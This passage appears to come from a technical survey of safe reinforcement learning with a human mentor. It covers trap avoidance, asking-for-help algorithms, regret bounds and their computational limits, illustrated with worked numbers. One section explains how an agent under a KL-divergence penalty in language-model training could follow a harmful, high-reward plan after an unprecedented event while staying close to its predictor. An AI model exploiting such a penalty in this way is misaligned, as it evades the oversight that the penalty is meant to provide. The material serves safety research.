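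The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current situation, so like the episode-by-episode comparison in the previous section, it leaves out the harm from any trap the agent has already entered. Protection against traps therefore comes from the theorem about unprecedented events. The performance results also hold only in the limit, so a designer can't use them to work out how many steps or questions the agent will need. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) later gave error bounds for finite times, but for the easier problem of imitating someone.

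### Why nobody can run it

Nobody can compute this agent exactly as defined. To find the probability of a single model, it would have to divide by a sum over infinitely many models, and its plans have no last step. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate version that examines only as many models as it needs and plans only as far ahead as the chosen accuracy requires. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, it plans 44 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, the planner must consider 8⁴⁴ sequences, or about 5 × 10³⁹.

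A cheaper substitute, common in training language models, is to build a model that predicts what people would do and penalise the agent for departing from its predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how this can fail. The usual penalty, the *KL divergence*, is the average of

ln(agent's probability of its actions / predictor's probability of the same actions)

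In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that follows Bayes' rule can't rule out much. It might assign a 1 in 1,000 chance to people now adopting some harmful plan and sticking to it. An agent that always follows this plan has a total divergence from the predictor of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the plan lasts. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward has a small divergence. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues propose a predictor that asks for help when it is unsure, but this too would need an impractical amount of computation.

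### Why one zero is fatal

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without world models. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input that describes its situation, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. The payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs:

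| Payoffs over five steps | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that maximised the sum would be indifferent between the two runs, but the second always ends in disaster at the third step, so the two perfect steps after it are worthless. Small risks also accumulate. A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, but less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

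Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to shrink to zero as the run length T grows. It would not be enough for the average regret per step to shrink to zero, because the agent could still be almost certain to die. The stronger requirement can be met because the designer chooses the algorithm's settings based on T, so an agent with a longer run is more careful from the start.

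The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. All the agent's information about safety comes from the mentor's choices.

### What one state reveals about another

To use those choices elsewhere, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: an action that the mentor chose in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state as what she would do there. If μ(s, a) is the payoff for action a in state s, and m(s) is the mentor's action, then

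|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for some fixed number L. Suppose a state is the size of a spot on an X-ray and L is 0.5 per millimetre. If a doctor has decided to leave a 3 mm spot alone, doing the same with a 3.1 mm spot lowers the payoff by at most 0.05 compared with her own decision about that spot.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the possible states lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which is consistent with an L of 1. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It therefore takes the risky action at least about 450,000 times, and its chance of survival is roughly 0.001%, while the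 mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the run is long enough.

They therefore also assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because any rule that brakes for an obstacle at 20 metres also brakes for one at 10. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are not too concentrated in small regions. If an opponent can choose the states freely, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*,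 which is a stricter condition.

### When the agent asks

The agent gives each policy in the class a weight and works as follows:

1. Draw a policy at random according to the weights, and take its action as a proposal.
2. Among the stored states in which the mentor chose that same action, find the one nearest to the current state.
3. If it is further away than a limit ε, ask the mentor, do what she does, and store the state with her answer.
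4. Otherwise, carry out the proposal.
5. Occasionally ask at random, even in familiar states, and lower the weight of every policy that would have given a different answer.

A state can be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another. Suppose the doctor has left a 2 mm spot alone and removed a 5 mm one, and ε is 0.5 mm. For a 2.3 mm spot, the agent can carry out a proposal to leave it alone, but it has to ask if the proposal is to remove it, because the removed spot nearest in size was 2.7 mm larger.

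The random questions make wrong proposals rare, and the questions about unfamiliar states limit the risk from each one. When the agent proposes an action the mentor would not have chosen, she has still chosen that action in a state within distance ε, so the added risk is at most L × ε. The total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink to zero as T grows.

### From survival to high reward

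An agent can avoid traps and still earn little reward, like a robot that never leaves its charging station. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with traps while asking for help ever more rarely. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Their measure of regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so unlike Cohen and Hutter's comparison, it counts all the reward the agent loses by entering a trap.

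The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. As an illustration, we can consider a million steps and states on a line, ignoring constants and logarithms.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Known algorithms make very few mistakes if they hear the mentor's answer after every step. The new agent asks at random about 32,000 times, or once every 32 steps, and learns only from those answers. Each mistake at one of these steps stands for about 32 mistakes in the whole run.
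2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** The agent also asks whenever its proposal is unfamiliar, with ε at 0.001. Each of the 32 mistakes then adds a risk of at most 0.001, which makes 0.032 in total.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** An error that can't be made good costs at most the reward of the whole run, which is a million if each step earns up to 1. A risk of 0.032 therefore costs at most about 32,000.

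The third reduction uses the same algorithm. The agent never observes payoffs, so they can't affect its behaviour, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that describe the chances of moving from one state to another. The guarantee then means the agent reaches any given set of states with almost the same probability as the mentor would. For this step, local generalization has to hold for the effects of actions, but not for the reward.

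### What the guarantee is worth

For states with n dimensions, the limits on both the regret and the number of questions grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this gives:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Reward lost, and questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent may ask at more than half of all steps and still lose more than half of the reward. The limit would fall to 10% only for runs of 10²² steps, compared with 10,000 steps in one dimension. This is because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of possible states. Dividing a line of length 1 into pieces of length 0.1 gives ten pieces, but dividing a ten-dimensional cube in the same way gives ten billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded data so that the mentor doesn't have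 to supply all the answers.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. In one version, the agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the whole class. According to a general formula they cite, this list has at most (41T)^d entries, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension of the class. With a million steps and a d of only 3, the limit is about 7 × 10²² entries.

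The agent must also measure distances perfectly, and those distances must reflect what matters for safety. In the CoinRun experiment, moving the coin changed only a few pixels, so an agent that compared raw images would have judged the new levels familiar. If the coin had been a deadly obstacle, local generalization would have required a very large L, and the guarantee would have been of little use.

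### Can these agents surpass their mentor?

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns the goal entirely from the mentor's choices. Nobody has to write a reward function for it, but it can't tell her good habits from her bad ones. Their theorem implies that it can't do much better than she does. The guarantee holds for any reward function r between 0 and 1, so it also holds for the reversed function 1 − r. An agent that earns at most 32,000 less than the mentor under 1 − r earns at most 32,000 more than she does under r. In the long run, therefore, both earn the same average reward per step.

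If the mentor always takes the long road out of habit, this agent learns to take it too. Cohen and Hutter's robot could discover the bridge's advantage because the robot observes its reward. With β at 0.8, it would cross even if the mentor never had, despite assigning a 10% probability to a collapse. The setting that lets it surpass her therefore also exposes it to a risk she never takes.

The table compares both agents with the version of Kosoy's agent that sees its reward.

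| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Finite number | No limit | Infinite number, with distances |
| What must include the truth | Finite list of hypotheses | List of world models and list of mentor models, possibly infinite | Class of mentor policies, possibly infinite |
| Agent sees the reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent's reward compared with | The best policy | The mentor from the agent's current position | The mentor from the same start |
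| Regret | About t^(3/4) | No finite bound | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Questions | About t^(1/4) | Ever rarer, at an unknown rate | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Kosoy's agent can match the best policy only if its advisor is sane, as defined in the previous section. The other two guarantees hold even with a bad mentor, though matching her may then be worth little. In one dimension, the regret of Plaut and colleagues' agent grows at the same rate as that of Kosoy's. Their agent asks far more questions, but it doesn't need a model of how the world works, and it can act in states that neither it nor the mentor has seen.

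### Learning with no mentor at all

There may be too few human supervisors for every deployed system to have one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025; presented at a conference in 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either follows that policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. It sees a noisy version of its reward only when it follows the policy.

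Distance again measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The agent never acts further than ln T from the centre of its experience, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, this limit is about 14 units. The agent divides the region inside the limit into small cubes and acts in each one until the results show that doing so is harmful. A mistake near the centre does limited harm, because the reward can fall only gradually with distance.

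Liaw and Plaut also show that this caution is sometimes necessary but sometimes useless. An agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very distant situations are common enough. But caution doesn't help if, for example, a run has 1,000 steps, every situation is 1,000 units from the centre, and the reward can fall by 1 per unit. Acting might then either earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. The agent could lose 999 by trying once to find out, or miss out on 1,000 by never trying, so no algorithm can guarantee a small loss.

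In less extreme cases, the regret grows at most as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus a term for situations outside the limit. For a million steps in one dimension, the first term alone is 1.9 million if the constant is 1. An agent that never acts loses at most a million, so the guarantee is useful only for runs longer than about 24 million steps.
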